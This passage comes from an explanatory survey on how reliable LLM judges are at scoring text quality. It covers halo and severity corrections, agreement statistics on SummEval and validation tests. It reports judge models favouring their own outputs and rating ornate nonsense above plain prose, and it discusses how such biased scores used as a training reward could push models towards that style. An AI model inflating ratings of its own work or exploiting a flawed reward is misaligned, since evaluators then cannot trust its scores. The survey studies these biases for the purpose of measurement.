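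The first comparison was between judges and people who had scored different essays on different criteria. The judges' average halo on the Portuguese essays was 0.26. For the people who scored the English essays, it was between 0.00 and 0.07 on one set and 0.26 on another, so the judges looked worse than the people on the first set and no better than those on the second.

Sunkavalli then had 11 judges score the same English essays on the same criteria as the people, and the result reversed:

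| English essay set | Judges' halo | Judges' median | The two people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set 7 | 0.07–0.36 | 0.19 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Set 8 (long narratives) | 0.27–0.58 | 0.37 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

No judge showed more halo than the more halo-prone person on either set. This doesn't establish that judges show less halo than people, because the human figures also changed. The same people had scored 0.00 to 0.26 when the model included only human raters. The change is possibly because 11 judges outnumber two people in the joint model. Its estimate of an essay's quality would then mostly follow the judges, and a person who disagreed with them about the whole essay would appear to show halo. Sunkavalli considers the question open and notes that the second comparison was added only after a reviewer criticized the first.

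There is firmer evidence for the remedy of scoring each criterion in a separate call. When six of the cheaper judges rescored 125 Portuguese essays this way, their median halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and it fell for five of the six. However, separate calls were not enough to keep GPT-3.5's criteria apart.

### Correcting severity with anchor essays

A researcher can estimate a judge's severity from a small set of texts that people have already scored, known as anchors. The simplest correction has three steps:

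1. People score a sample of the texts with the same rubric as the judge.
2. The judge scores the same sample, and the researcher calculates the average gap.
3. The researcher subtracts that gap from all the judge's other scores.

On the Portuguese essays, this correction reduced the judges' typical error from 191 points to 167 with 10 anchors, 162 with 30 and 160 with 100. The audit recommends using 30 to 100 anchors. The gains shrink quickly because more anchors improve the estimate of the average gap between judge and human scores but don't reduce disagreements about individual essays. If those disagreements are still about 160 points after the correction, the estimated gap is typically wrong by about 160 / √10 ≈ 51 points with 10 anchors and 16 with 100.

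Rescaling the judge's scores as well as shifting them lowered the error to 154, though the difference was too small to be sure of. A more flexible method, which matched the judge's percentiles to the human ones, did worse (178) because it overfitted the anchors.

The correction makes a large difference to pass-or-fail results. With a pass mark of 600, 56% of all essays passed on the human score but failed on Nova Lite's uncorrected score, and 1% did the reverse. After a correction based on 100 anchors, these figures were 10% and 16%. The judge still misclassified about one in four essays, so Sunkavalli concludes that none of these judges should make pass-or-fail decisions alone.

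Anchors can also reveal drift. Scoring the same 20 essays with the old and new versions of a judge would detect four of the five version changes at least 86% of the time. Detecting the smallest change, 19 points, would take about 100 essays.

The anchors for machine-written text should come from the kind of text being evaluated, because the severity of the judges in the audit differed between the two collections. Grammar, cohesion and fluency would each need a separate correction, because a judge may be strict about one and lenient about another.

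### Favouring its own writing

Subtracting one average gap cannot correct a judge that favours particular systems. A judge might, for example, score its own text higher. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) measured this self-preference by comparing the scores a model gave its own texts with those it gave other models' texts. It also examined whether self-preference was related to how well a model recognized its own writing.

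The weakness of that comparison, as Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, explain, is that a model may give its own texts higher scores because they are better. Comparing the model's scores for its own texts with human scores doesn't solve the problem either, since the model may be more lenient than people towards every text. Their method deals with both problems by fitting a regression to all the scores at once. In simplified form:

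judge's score = a + b × human score + c (if the judge wrote the text) + d (if a related model wrote it)

The term a accounts for the judge's leniency, and b for how closely its scores follow the human ones. The term c is the self-preference, and d is a preference for other models in the same family. Suppose a is 0, b is 0.8 and c is 0.25, and people give two texts the same score of 0.5. The judge would give another model's text 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 and its own text 0.40 + 0.25 = 0.65.

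Spiliopoulou and colleagues collected 5,364 answers from nine Claude, GPT, Llama and Mistral models to questions and summarization tasks. Three trained people and all nine models scored each answer on six qualities. GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers. Two older Claude models showed almost no self-preference, and Llama 3 8B scored its own answers more harshly than other models' answers. The Claude and GPT judges also favoured answers from their own model families, while the Llama and Mistral judges did not.

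The preferences were small, but so were the differences between the systems. Most average scores were between 0.90 and 1.0, the top of the scale. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o could differ by only 0.02, about the size of the self-preference, so the choice of judge could decide which scored higher.

The method depends on the human scores capturing differences in quality. If a model's answers are better in a way that people overlook, the regression attributes the extra points to self-preference. The three people agreed completely on 81% of scores, but most answers were good, and Krippendorff's alpha averaged only 0.28. As a check, the researchers replaced the human scores with those of judges from other model families and got similar results.

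None of the six qualities was grammar, cohesion or fluency. The closest was logical robustness, meaning whether the reasoning follows a clear flow. Self-preference also varied by quality, so it could be higher or lower than average for fluency. The GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, showed more of it on logical correctness than on most other qualities.

There is reason to expect some self-preference in fluency scores. Earlier work cited by Spiliopoulou and colleagues found that judges tend to give higher scores to low-perplexity text. A model's own phrasing is usually predictable to that model, and a judge could easily rate predictable phrasing as natural when it is not. When there are no human scores, the study suggests using judges from several model families, which would make it less likely that one family's biases determine the result.

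### Longer answers

The same data show how a judge can appear to prefer length. The LLM judges gave longer answers higher scores on all six qualities, even conciseness, which the rubric defined as staying on the subject. But the link between length and the judges' scores effectively disappeared when Spiliopoulou and colleagues controlled for the human scores in their regression.

This means the judges gave longer answers no more credit than the human scores would predict. The longer answers may have been better, since a complete answer often needs more words. Or people and judges may share an unjustified preference for length, which this method cannot detect because the human scores are its standard.

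The result may not apply to fluency, since being longer doesn't make a text more fluent. To test a judge, a researcher can add a few equally well-written sentences to a text and have the judge grade it again. If the fluency score regularly rises, the judge is rewarding length.

### Plain sentences and literary nonsense

Christoph Heilig, a researcher at Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich, found a stranger preference in OpenAI's models. A March 2026 report by the news agency AFP, published in The Star as *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm*, describes his experiments. Heilig started with three plain sentences about a man who walks down a street in the rain and sees a surveillance camera. He then wrote increasingly far-fetched versions, adding words from categories such as the body, film noir and technical jargon, and asked the models to rate each version's literary quality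 out of 10.

The most extreme versions were close to meaningless. One begins "Goetterdaemmerung's corpus haemorrhaged through cryptographic hash" and ends with photons that whisper prayers. Over many repetitions, the models consistently rated such text above the plain text, even with reasoning turned on. The tests covered models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, so they do not show whether the GPT-6 models share this preference.

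The Star's report gives no average scores, so the size of the effect is unclear. It also includes no response from OpenAI. Heilig had published a similar experiment in August 2025 and later noticed GPT calling some of the test phrases a "literary experiment". Heilig suspects that someone at OpenAI modified the model to recognize them. The published phrases may instead have entered the training data. Either way, a repeat of the test would need new nonsense phrases.

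Literary quality is broader than fluency. A reader might find a strange image original but hard to read, so a model that rates a text highly for literary quality wouldn't necessarily call it fluent. The preference Heilig found might still carry over to fluency scores, because in tests by Hu and colleagues GPT-3.5 graded in much the same way whatever criterion the prompt named. Repeating Heilig's experiment with a fluency rubric would test this.

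*What is Good?* (2026) weakened literary passages one feature at a time, such as vocabulary, rhythm or sentence structure. The ratings of the two models it tested depended much more on structure and voice than on vocabulary. Heilig, by contrast, raised ratings largely by adding unusual words. The two findings are compatible because the added words also changed the structure and voice of the plain sentences. In addition, a feature whose absence lowers ratings only slightly could still raise them when a text is full of it.

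*What is Good?* also found that the models' stated reasons did not always match their scores. A judge's praise for an image or a rhythm is therefore weak evidence of why it gave a high score.

People can be impressed by empty writing too. Henry Shevlin, a University of Cambridge researcher who commented on Heilig's work, doubted that the models' weakness differed much from human ones. In *LLMs Generate Kitsch*, Klinge, Ortlieb and Koller (2026) note that machine-made works can seem generic and hollow, yet often receive better ratings than human ones in controlled studies. They argue that language models systematically produce kitsch. In their experiment, readers found machine-written stories kitschier than human ones once the analysis accounted for how each reader defined kitsch.

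### Judge scores as a training reward

Such a preference matters more if the judge's scores help train another model. In one common form of reinforcement learning, the model writes several drafts for the same prompt and the judge scores them. Training then makes drafts with above-average scores more likely and the others less likely.

Suppose a judge scores a plain draft at 6, an ornate but meaningless one at 8, and an ungrammatical one at 4. The average is 6, so the drafts are 0, +2 and −2 points from it. Training then pushes the model towards ornate nonsense as strongly as away from bad grammar.

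Strictness does much less harm here. A judge that is two points stricter would give the same drafts 4, 6 and 2. The average falls to 4 and the differences from it are still 0, +2 and −2, so the model learns the same thing. A judge's preference for its own model family would cancel in the same way if every draft got the same bonus. But if drafts closer to the judge's own style got a larger bonus, training would move the model towards that style.

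Heilig warns that as companies use models to judge one another's work, such preferences could pass from one version to the next. The tests found the effect in several successive GPT models, which is consistent with that warning, but shared training data or a liking for ornate prose among the people who rate text for OpenAI could also explain it. The experiments that The Star describes measured the ratings of finished models, so they cannot show that judge scores caused the pattern.

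Klinge and colleagues similarly attribute kitsch to the way language models are trained. Their readers' judgements support the claim that the stories are kitschier, but comparing finished stories cannot show which part of training is responsible. The claim that judge scores in training play a role in either preference is therefore an argument that these experiments have not confirmed.

A direct test would be to train two copies of a model on the same prompts, rewarding one with the suspect judge's scores and the other with human ratings. If only the first copy drifted towards ornate nonsense, the judge's scores would be the likely cause. People would need to read the texts to compare them, since the judge would probably score the change as an improvement.

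## How far the scores match human ratings

Researchers usually justify using an LLM judge by reporting how closely its scores match human ratings. This figure can differ widely for the same judge, depending on who rated the texts, which statistic the researchers calculate and how much the texts vary in quality.

### Experts and crowdworkers

Studies that test judges on SummEval mostly compare them with its three experts and ignore its five crowdworkers. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) compared one judge, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, with both panels. The judge gave all 1,600 summaries an expected score on each criterion. The table shows how its scores correlated with each panel's average and how well people did at the same task.

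| Criterion | Judge and experts | Judge and crowd | Experts and crowd | One crowdworker and the other four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency | 0.433 | 0.028 | 0.052 | 0.618 |
| Coherence | 0.568 | 0.030 | 0.040 | 0.627 |
| Relevance | 0.594 | 0.073 | 0.072 | 0.613 |
| Consistency | 0.605 | 0.025 | 0.006 | 0.628 |

This judge looks moderately good when compared with the experts' fluency ratings but useless when compared with the crowd's.

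The experts' average rating predicted the crowd's ratings no better than the judge did, so a weak judge can't explain the gap. Fabbri and colleagues had already found almost no correlation between the expert and crowd ratings when they released SummEval, and they used the expert ratings from then on.

Larger judges generally agreed more with the experts, but their agreement with the crowd stayed near zero. Narayanan tested six Qwen2.5 models, the largest with 64 times as many parameters as the smallest. Averaged over the four criteria, the correlation with the experts rose from 0.133 for the smallest model to 0.550 for the largest, while the correlation with the crowd stayed between 0.019 and 0.053. On fluency, the correlation with the experts fell from 0.393 for the 7-billion-parameter model to 0.265 for the 14-billion-parameter model, then rose to 0.433 for the 32-billion-parameter model.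 Narayanan suspects that the drop reflects sensitivity to prompt wording.

It would be natural to suspect the crowdworkers of clicking at random, but the last column of the table rules that out. Each crowdworker's scores predicted the other four's quite well. A standard formula estimates the reliability of a panel's average from the reliability of one rater:

R(k) = k × R(1) / (1 + (k − 1) × R(1))

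Here k is the number of raters, and R(1) is the correlation between two single raters. For the crowd's fluency scores, R(1) is 0.484, which gives a reliability of 0.82 for the average of five raters. The reliability for the average of the three experts is 0.89. Researchers often correct a correlation for noise in the ratings by dividing it by the square root of this reliability. This barely changes the correlation between the judge and the crowd, which goes from 0.028 to 0.028 / √0.82 ≈ 0.03.

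Reliability measures whether raters agree with one another, and they can agree while scoring something other than what they were asked about. Suppose five people were asked to rate the fluency of news summaries but scored each one by how interesting they found the story. They might agree well, which would make their average reliable, but it would be a poor measure of the quality of the sentences.

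Narayanan looked for signs of this by calculating how much of the variation in each panel's scores depended on which program wrote the summary and how much on which article it summarized. For fluency, the program accounted for 24% of the variation in the experts' scores but only 1% in the crowd's, about what chance would produce. The article accounted for 11% in the crowd's scores, compared with about 6% expected by chance. The crowd therefore rated summaries of some articles higher than summaries of others, whichever program had written them. These two factors leave nearly 90% of the variation in the crowd's scores unexplained, so we don't know what most of the crowdworkers' agreement was based on.

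A halo effect can't explain why the crowdworkers' scores differed from the experts', although the crowdworkers gave similar scores for different criteria. If they had rated overall quality every time, their overall scores should have followed the experts' overall scores, but the correlation was only 0.068. Summary length doesn't explain the difference either, since it had almost no correlation with the crowdworkers' fluency scores.

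The experts and crowdworkers had the same instructions, but the experts scored the summaries in two rounds and could see one another's first scores in the second. The crowdworkers worked alone and had one round. Agreement among the experts, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, rose from 0.41 in the first round to 0.71 in the second. The crowdworkers' alpha was 0.49, slightly higher than the experts' in the first round.

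Narayanan warns against concluding that crowdworkers do poor work. SummEval's crowdworkers were screened native English speakers who earned an average of $12 an hour. The data don't show which panel was right about fluency, but only the experts' ratings are useful for ranking the 16 programs, because the crowd's ratings hardly differ from one program to the next.

The result comes from one collection of human ratings, one family of judges and one prompt for each criterion. Repeating it on individual texts would be hard because Narayanan examined 13 collections and found that only SummEval had everything the comparison needs. Many of the others combine all their raters' scores into one, so they don't show this kind of disagreement.

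### Correlation and alpha can point in opposite directions

Suppose the experts give four summaries 5, 5, 5 and 4 for fluency, and a judge gives them 3, 3, 3 and 2. The correlation is 1, but Krippendorff's alpha is negative. Its interval version, which squares the gaps between scores, is:

alpha = 1 − (average squared gap on the same text) / (average squared gap between any two scores)

The judge always scores 2 points below the experts, so the first average is 4. The eight scores form 28 pairs, whose squared gaps add up to 76, so the second average is 76 / 28 ≈ 2.71. Alpha is 1 − 4 / 2.71 ≈ −0.47. It is negative because the judge's and experts' scores for the same summary are typically further apart than two of the eight scores picked at random.

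A second judge might give the same summaries 5, 5, 4 and 5. Its average matches the experts', but it marks down the wrong summary. Its correlation with the experts is −0.33 and its alpha is −0.17, so the first judge has the higher correlation and the second has the higher alpha. The first judge is better for finding the summary that reads worst, but it would be useless with a pass mark of 4, because every summary would fail.

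Adding 2 points to all the first judge's scores would raise its alpha to 1, but no such correction would help the second judge. When correlation is high and alpha is low, the judge's scores probably differ from the human ratings by a constant amount, which is much easier to fix than a bad ordering.

Published results on SummEval show the same contrast. Narayanan's judge had a correlation of 0.433 with the experts on fluency, while Haldar and colleagues' two judges had alphas of −0.38 and −0.19 on the same 1,600 summaries. The studies' different judges and rubrics aren't needed to explain the change of sign, because Haldar and colleagues' own judges also had positive rank correlations with the experts.

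The share of identical scores can be even more misleading than either statistic. A program that always printed 5 would match the median expert rating for fluency on 86% of the summaries. Its correlation with the expert ratings would be undefined, because its scores never vary.

### Why agreement depends on the range of quality

It is easier to rank texts when they differ a lot. Suppose that a judge's score is the true quality of a text plus a random error, and that the errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The correlation between its scores and true quality is:

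r = s / √(s² + e²)

If a judge's errors are independent of true quality, its scores correlate with true quality at s / √(s² + e²), where s is the standard deviation of true quality and e is that of the judge's errors, taken here as 0.5. If the texts range from gibberish to polished prose, s might be 1, and the correlation is 1 / √1.25 ≈ 0.89. If all the texts are competent, s might be 0.25, and the correlation falls to 0.25 / √0.3125 ≈ 0.45, even though the judge's errors are the same size.

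Human ratings contain errors too. If those errors also have a standard deviation of 0.5, the correlation between the judge's scores and the human ratings is 0.80 for the varied texts and 0.20 for the competent ones.

Most of what current models write is fluent. SummEval's summaries come from 16 programs older than today's LLM summarizers, and Haldar and colleagues note that these summaries contain more surface errors than current output would. If newer summaries also vary less in fluency, a judge that correlates at 0.43 with SummEval's fluency ratings might have a lower correlation on them, even if its errors stayed the same size. A low correlation on such texts therefore doesn't prove that the judge is bad.

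### High agreement on steered and edited models

Studies that deliberately change a model often report much closer agreement than this. In *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models* (Diallo, Dworatzyk and colleagues, 2026), 190 people gave over 7,000 ratings to texts from a version of Llama 3 steered towards six emotions, such as joy and disgust, at eight strengths ranging from no steering to strong steering. The abstract reports an average correlation of 0.78 between human and model-based quality ratings, with a range of 0.16 to 0.99.

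According to the results section, those correlations are for emotional intensity, not the quality of the writing. They compare people's ratings of how strongly a text expresses an emotion with the output of a small emotion classifier. People also rated how comprehensible each text was, from 0 to 7, as did the model that wrote the texts. Diallo and colleagues report that the human and model comprehensibility scores "align closely" as steering grows stronger, but they give no correlation for them. Comprehensibility also isn't quite the same as fluency. They acknowledge that some people may have judged the grammar while others marked down difficult ideas.

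The correlations measure agreement on emotion, and they are higher than they would be for single texts because they compare averages. Each correlation uses only eight pairs of averages, one for each steering strength. Each human average covers 190 ratings, so most individual disagreements cancel out.

The emotion results illustrate how the range of ratings affects the correlation. When Diallo and colleagues steered the model towards disgust, people's average rating of disgust rose from 0.75 to 4.86, and the correlation with the classifier was 0.985. Steering towards surprise hardly worked. The average rating fell from 1.47 to 1.18, and the correlation was 0.157. Even a good classifier would have had difficulty detecting so small a change. But people also disagreed much more about surprise than about the other emotions, so the narrow range may not be the only cause of the low correlation.

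Comprehensibility also varied widely. Steering towards disgust at the highest strength cut the average rating from 5.83 to 2.77. A strong correlation between human and model ratings would have been easy to get on texts that vary this much, and would have shown little about how well the model ranks texts that are all easy to understand.

*Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, October 2026) provides better evidence on fluency. Model editing changes a particular fact that a model has learned. For example, the researchers edited a model to place a German railway station in Switzerland, then asked it for the official languages of the station's country. Some edits damage the model so badly that it writes broken text, so DeepSeek V4 Flash scored the answers for fluency from 0 (not language, or no text at all) to 5 (fluent, well-formed prose).

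To check the judge, people scored 100 of the answers with the same rubric. For fluency, their scores and the judge's had an ordinary correlation of 0.861 and a rank correlation of 0.753. The judge was about as strict as the people, with an average score of 4.34 compared with their 4.39. Ye and colleagues do not report how many people took part or how widely the scores varied.

A few broken texts could produce much of that agreement. Suppose two raters both give 0 to ten gibberish texts, and each tosses a coin to decide whether to give each of the other 90 texts a 4 or a 5. The correlation between their scores is about 0.89, even though they agree on the fluent texts only by chance. The rank correlation is only about 0.33, because it gives less weight to how far the gibberish scores below the other texts. In the editing study, the rank correlation was much closer to the ordinary correlation,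 which suggests that the judge and the people agreed about more than the worst failures.

A wider range of quality alone probably can't explain why the correlation was so much higher than on SummEval. Under the simple formula above, Narayanan's 0.433 implies that quality varied 0.48 times as much as the judge's errors, and Ye and colleagues' 0.861 implies that it varied 1.69 times as much. If both judges made errors of the same size, the quality of the edited answers would have had to vary about 3.5 times as much as that of the SummEval summaries.

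That is hard to reconcile with the scores. About 86% of the median expert ratings on SummEval are 5, about 5% are 4 and the rest are 3 or lower, so the standard deviation of these ratings is at least 0.6. The standard deviation of the edited answers' scores would then have to be about 2.1. But scores between 0 and 5 that average 4.39 can't have a standard deviation above 1.64, even if every score is 0 or 5.

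This is a rough estimate, because the two studies used different scales and the formula ignores errors by the human raters. Range could explain part of the difference, but the editing study's judge probably also made smaller errors, because it is a newer model and the people who checked it used the same rubric. The judge and the researchers also shared a rubric in the steering study by Macocco and colleagues, where they reached a kappa of 0.62 for fluency. SummEval's raters, by contrast, never saw the prompt that Narayanan gave the judge.

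### Languages other than English

Nearly all these comparisons used English texts. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) reviews how researchers have used LLM judges in other languages. The reviewers searched a large archive of language-technology papers, up to November 2025, and found 650 that mentioned LLM judges. They kept 33 after narrowing the search to multilingual work and checking the results by hand.

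Of those 33 papers, 23 compared the judge's judgments with people's or with established correct answers in at least one language. Two checked only whether the judge was consistent, and eight did not check the judge. Three of those eight used judges on languages with little digital text, such as Nepali and Yorùbá. The Nepali study used GPT-4o as its only judge and relied on earlier research into the languages the model covers.

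Some of the 23 papers that checked their judge against human ratings did not do so in every language they used it for. Mendonca and colleagues, for example, built a judge of dialogue coherence for English, French, German, Italian and Chinese, but compared it with human ratings only in English. English was convenient because a set of ratings already existed, but it was also the language in which the judge was least likely to fail.

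Results are probably worse in other languages. Watts and colleagues found that judges agreed less with people when scoring single texts, particularly in Bengali and Odia. Fu and Liu measured how consistent judges' verdicts were across 25 languages and found an average kappa of only about 0.3. Consistency was especially poor for languages with little digital text, and neither a larger model nor multilingual training directly improved it.

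LLM judges can also score either higher or lower than people do. Hada and colleagues found that GPT-4 tended to give higher scores than people when the people disagreed with one another, especially in languages with less digital text and those that do not use the Latin alphabet. On SummEval, by contrast, Haldar and colleagues' judges gave much lower fluency scores than the experts did. Correcting a judge's Bengali scores for the strictness measured in English could therefore make them less accurate.

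Most of this evidence concerns tasks other than grading fluency, and the models are older than today's. Still, a judge that knows a language poorly is clearly at a disadvantage when judging whether a sentence sounds natural. Even fluent speakers can misjudge a text in a dialect they don't know, so the reviewers recommend recording the human raters' language skills and which group of speakers they represent. They also suggest keeping older metrics that compare a text with a reference answer, because these can catch output in the wrong variety of a language.

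### Validating a judge

A researcher can avoid most of these problems by having people score a sample of the texts the judge will grade. SummEval's old news summaries are a poor substitute for current chatbot replies, because the faults and the range of quality will differ. The raters should score each criterion separately, since a judge can match people's scores on coherence but not on fluency. They also shouldn't see one another's scores until they finish, or they will seem to agree more than they do.

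The results should then name the panel and include both a correlation and the average gap. For example:

> Three professional editors independently scored 100 of our system's news summaries for fluency from 1 to 5. The judge's scores correlated at 0.43 with the editors' average and were on average 0.8 points lower. One editor's scores correlated at 0.60 with the average of the other two. The editors' average scores had a standard deviation of 0.5.

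The editors' agreement with one another shows how well a person does at the same task. On SummEval, one expert's fluency scores correlated at 0.794 with the average of the other two, though the experts saw each other's scores, which probably raised that figure. The standard deviation shows whether the texts were of similar quality. The 0.8-point gap can be used as a correction, as with the anchor essays, if the judge will apply a fixed pass mark.

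With 100 texts, a correlation of 0.43 with human ratings has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.26 to 0.58, and with 50 texts the interval widens to about 0.17 to 0.63. Samples of this size are large enough to identify a useless judge, but too small to reliably show which of two decent judges is better.

A researcher comparing systems should also check that the human scores differ between systems. SummEval's crowd ratings would fail this check, although they pass the usual reliability tests.

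None of these figures answers the practical question of whether the judge can replace a human rater. No correlation marks the point where a judge becomes good enough, as Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, point out. They propose a procedure that gives a yes-or-no answer:

1. At least three people and the judge score the same texts, usually 50 to 100 of them.
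2. The researcher sets one person aside. For each text, the researcher measures how far that person's score and the judge's score are from the scores of the remaining people.
3. The researcher calculates the share of texts on which the judge was at least as close as the person, and the share on which the person was at least as close as the judge. Ties count for both.
4. A statistical test checks whether the judge's share is higher than the person's share minus a margin. The margin allows for the judge being cheaper.
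5. The researcher repeats this for every person, with a correction for running several tests. The judge passes if it beats at least half of them.

Suppose three people give a summary 5, 5 and 4, and the judge's expected score is 4.6. The researcher sets aside the third person's 4 and compares it and the judge's score with the two remaining scores. The judge is 0.4 points away from them and the third person is 1 point away, so the judge wins on this summary.

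Suppose that over 100 summaries the judge is closer on 25, the person is closer on 30 and they tie on 45. Counting ties for both, the judge's share is 0.70 and the person's is 0.75. Calderon and colleagues recommend a margin of 0.2 when the people are experts, so the judge's share has to be reliably above 0.55, and it is (p ≈ 0.02, before any correction for repeated tests). With the same proportions over only 50 summaries, the result would be inconclusive (p ≈ 0.08). The 0.2 margin is generous enough that a judge can be a little worse than every expert and still pass. For crowdworkers, who cost less to hire, Calderon and colleagues recommend a stricter margin of 0.1.

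They applied the test to six models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. On SummEval's four criteria combined, no model beat any of the three experts. When each criterion was tested separately, most of the models passed for coherence and relevance but failed for consistency and fluency. The experts had seen one another's scores, which probably made their ratings more alike and the test harder for the models to pass.

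Adding four examples with human scores to the prompt enabled two models, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o mini, to pass on the four criteria together. No model passed when asked for step-by-step reasoning. Calderon and colleagues think the examples brought the judges' scores into line with the experts' use of the scale. If so, the failures were largely due to differences in strictness, which is consistent with the negative alphas for fluency. They did not break this result down by criterion, so it doesn't show whether either model would pass on fluency alone.

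The test should be read alongside a correlation. Without examples in the prompt, the small model Mistral 7B had the weakest correlation with SummEval's experts, at 0.12, and GPT-4o had the strongest, at 0.54. Yet 62% of the time, Mistral's score was at least as close to the other experts' scores as a randomly chosen expert's was, compared with 48% for GPT-4o. This is partly because so many expert scores are at the top of the scale. A judge that gives nearly everything a high score will usually be close to the experts, even if it can't tell a good summary from a bad one.

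The original procedure requires the same people to score all the texts, which is often impractical in a large project. *AltRA-Test* (2026) removes that requirement. It repeatedly draws a random sample of texts and a few human scores for each one, then replaces one of the human scores with the judge's. The judge passes if the mixed panels agree about as well as the all-human panels. About 100 texts are often enough. In experiments on real data, LLMs passed in about half of the setups. The outcome depended mainly on the task, so a pass on one task is weak evidence that the judge can replace people on another.
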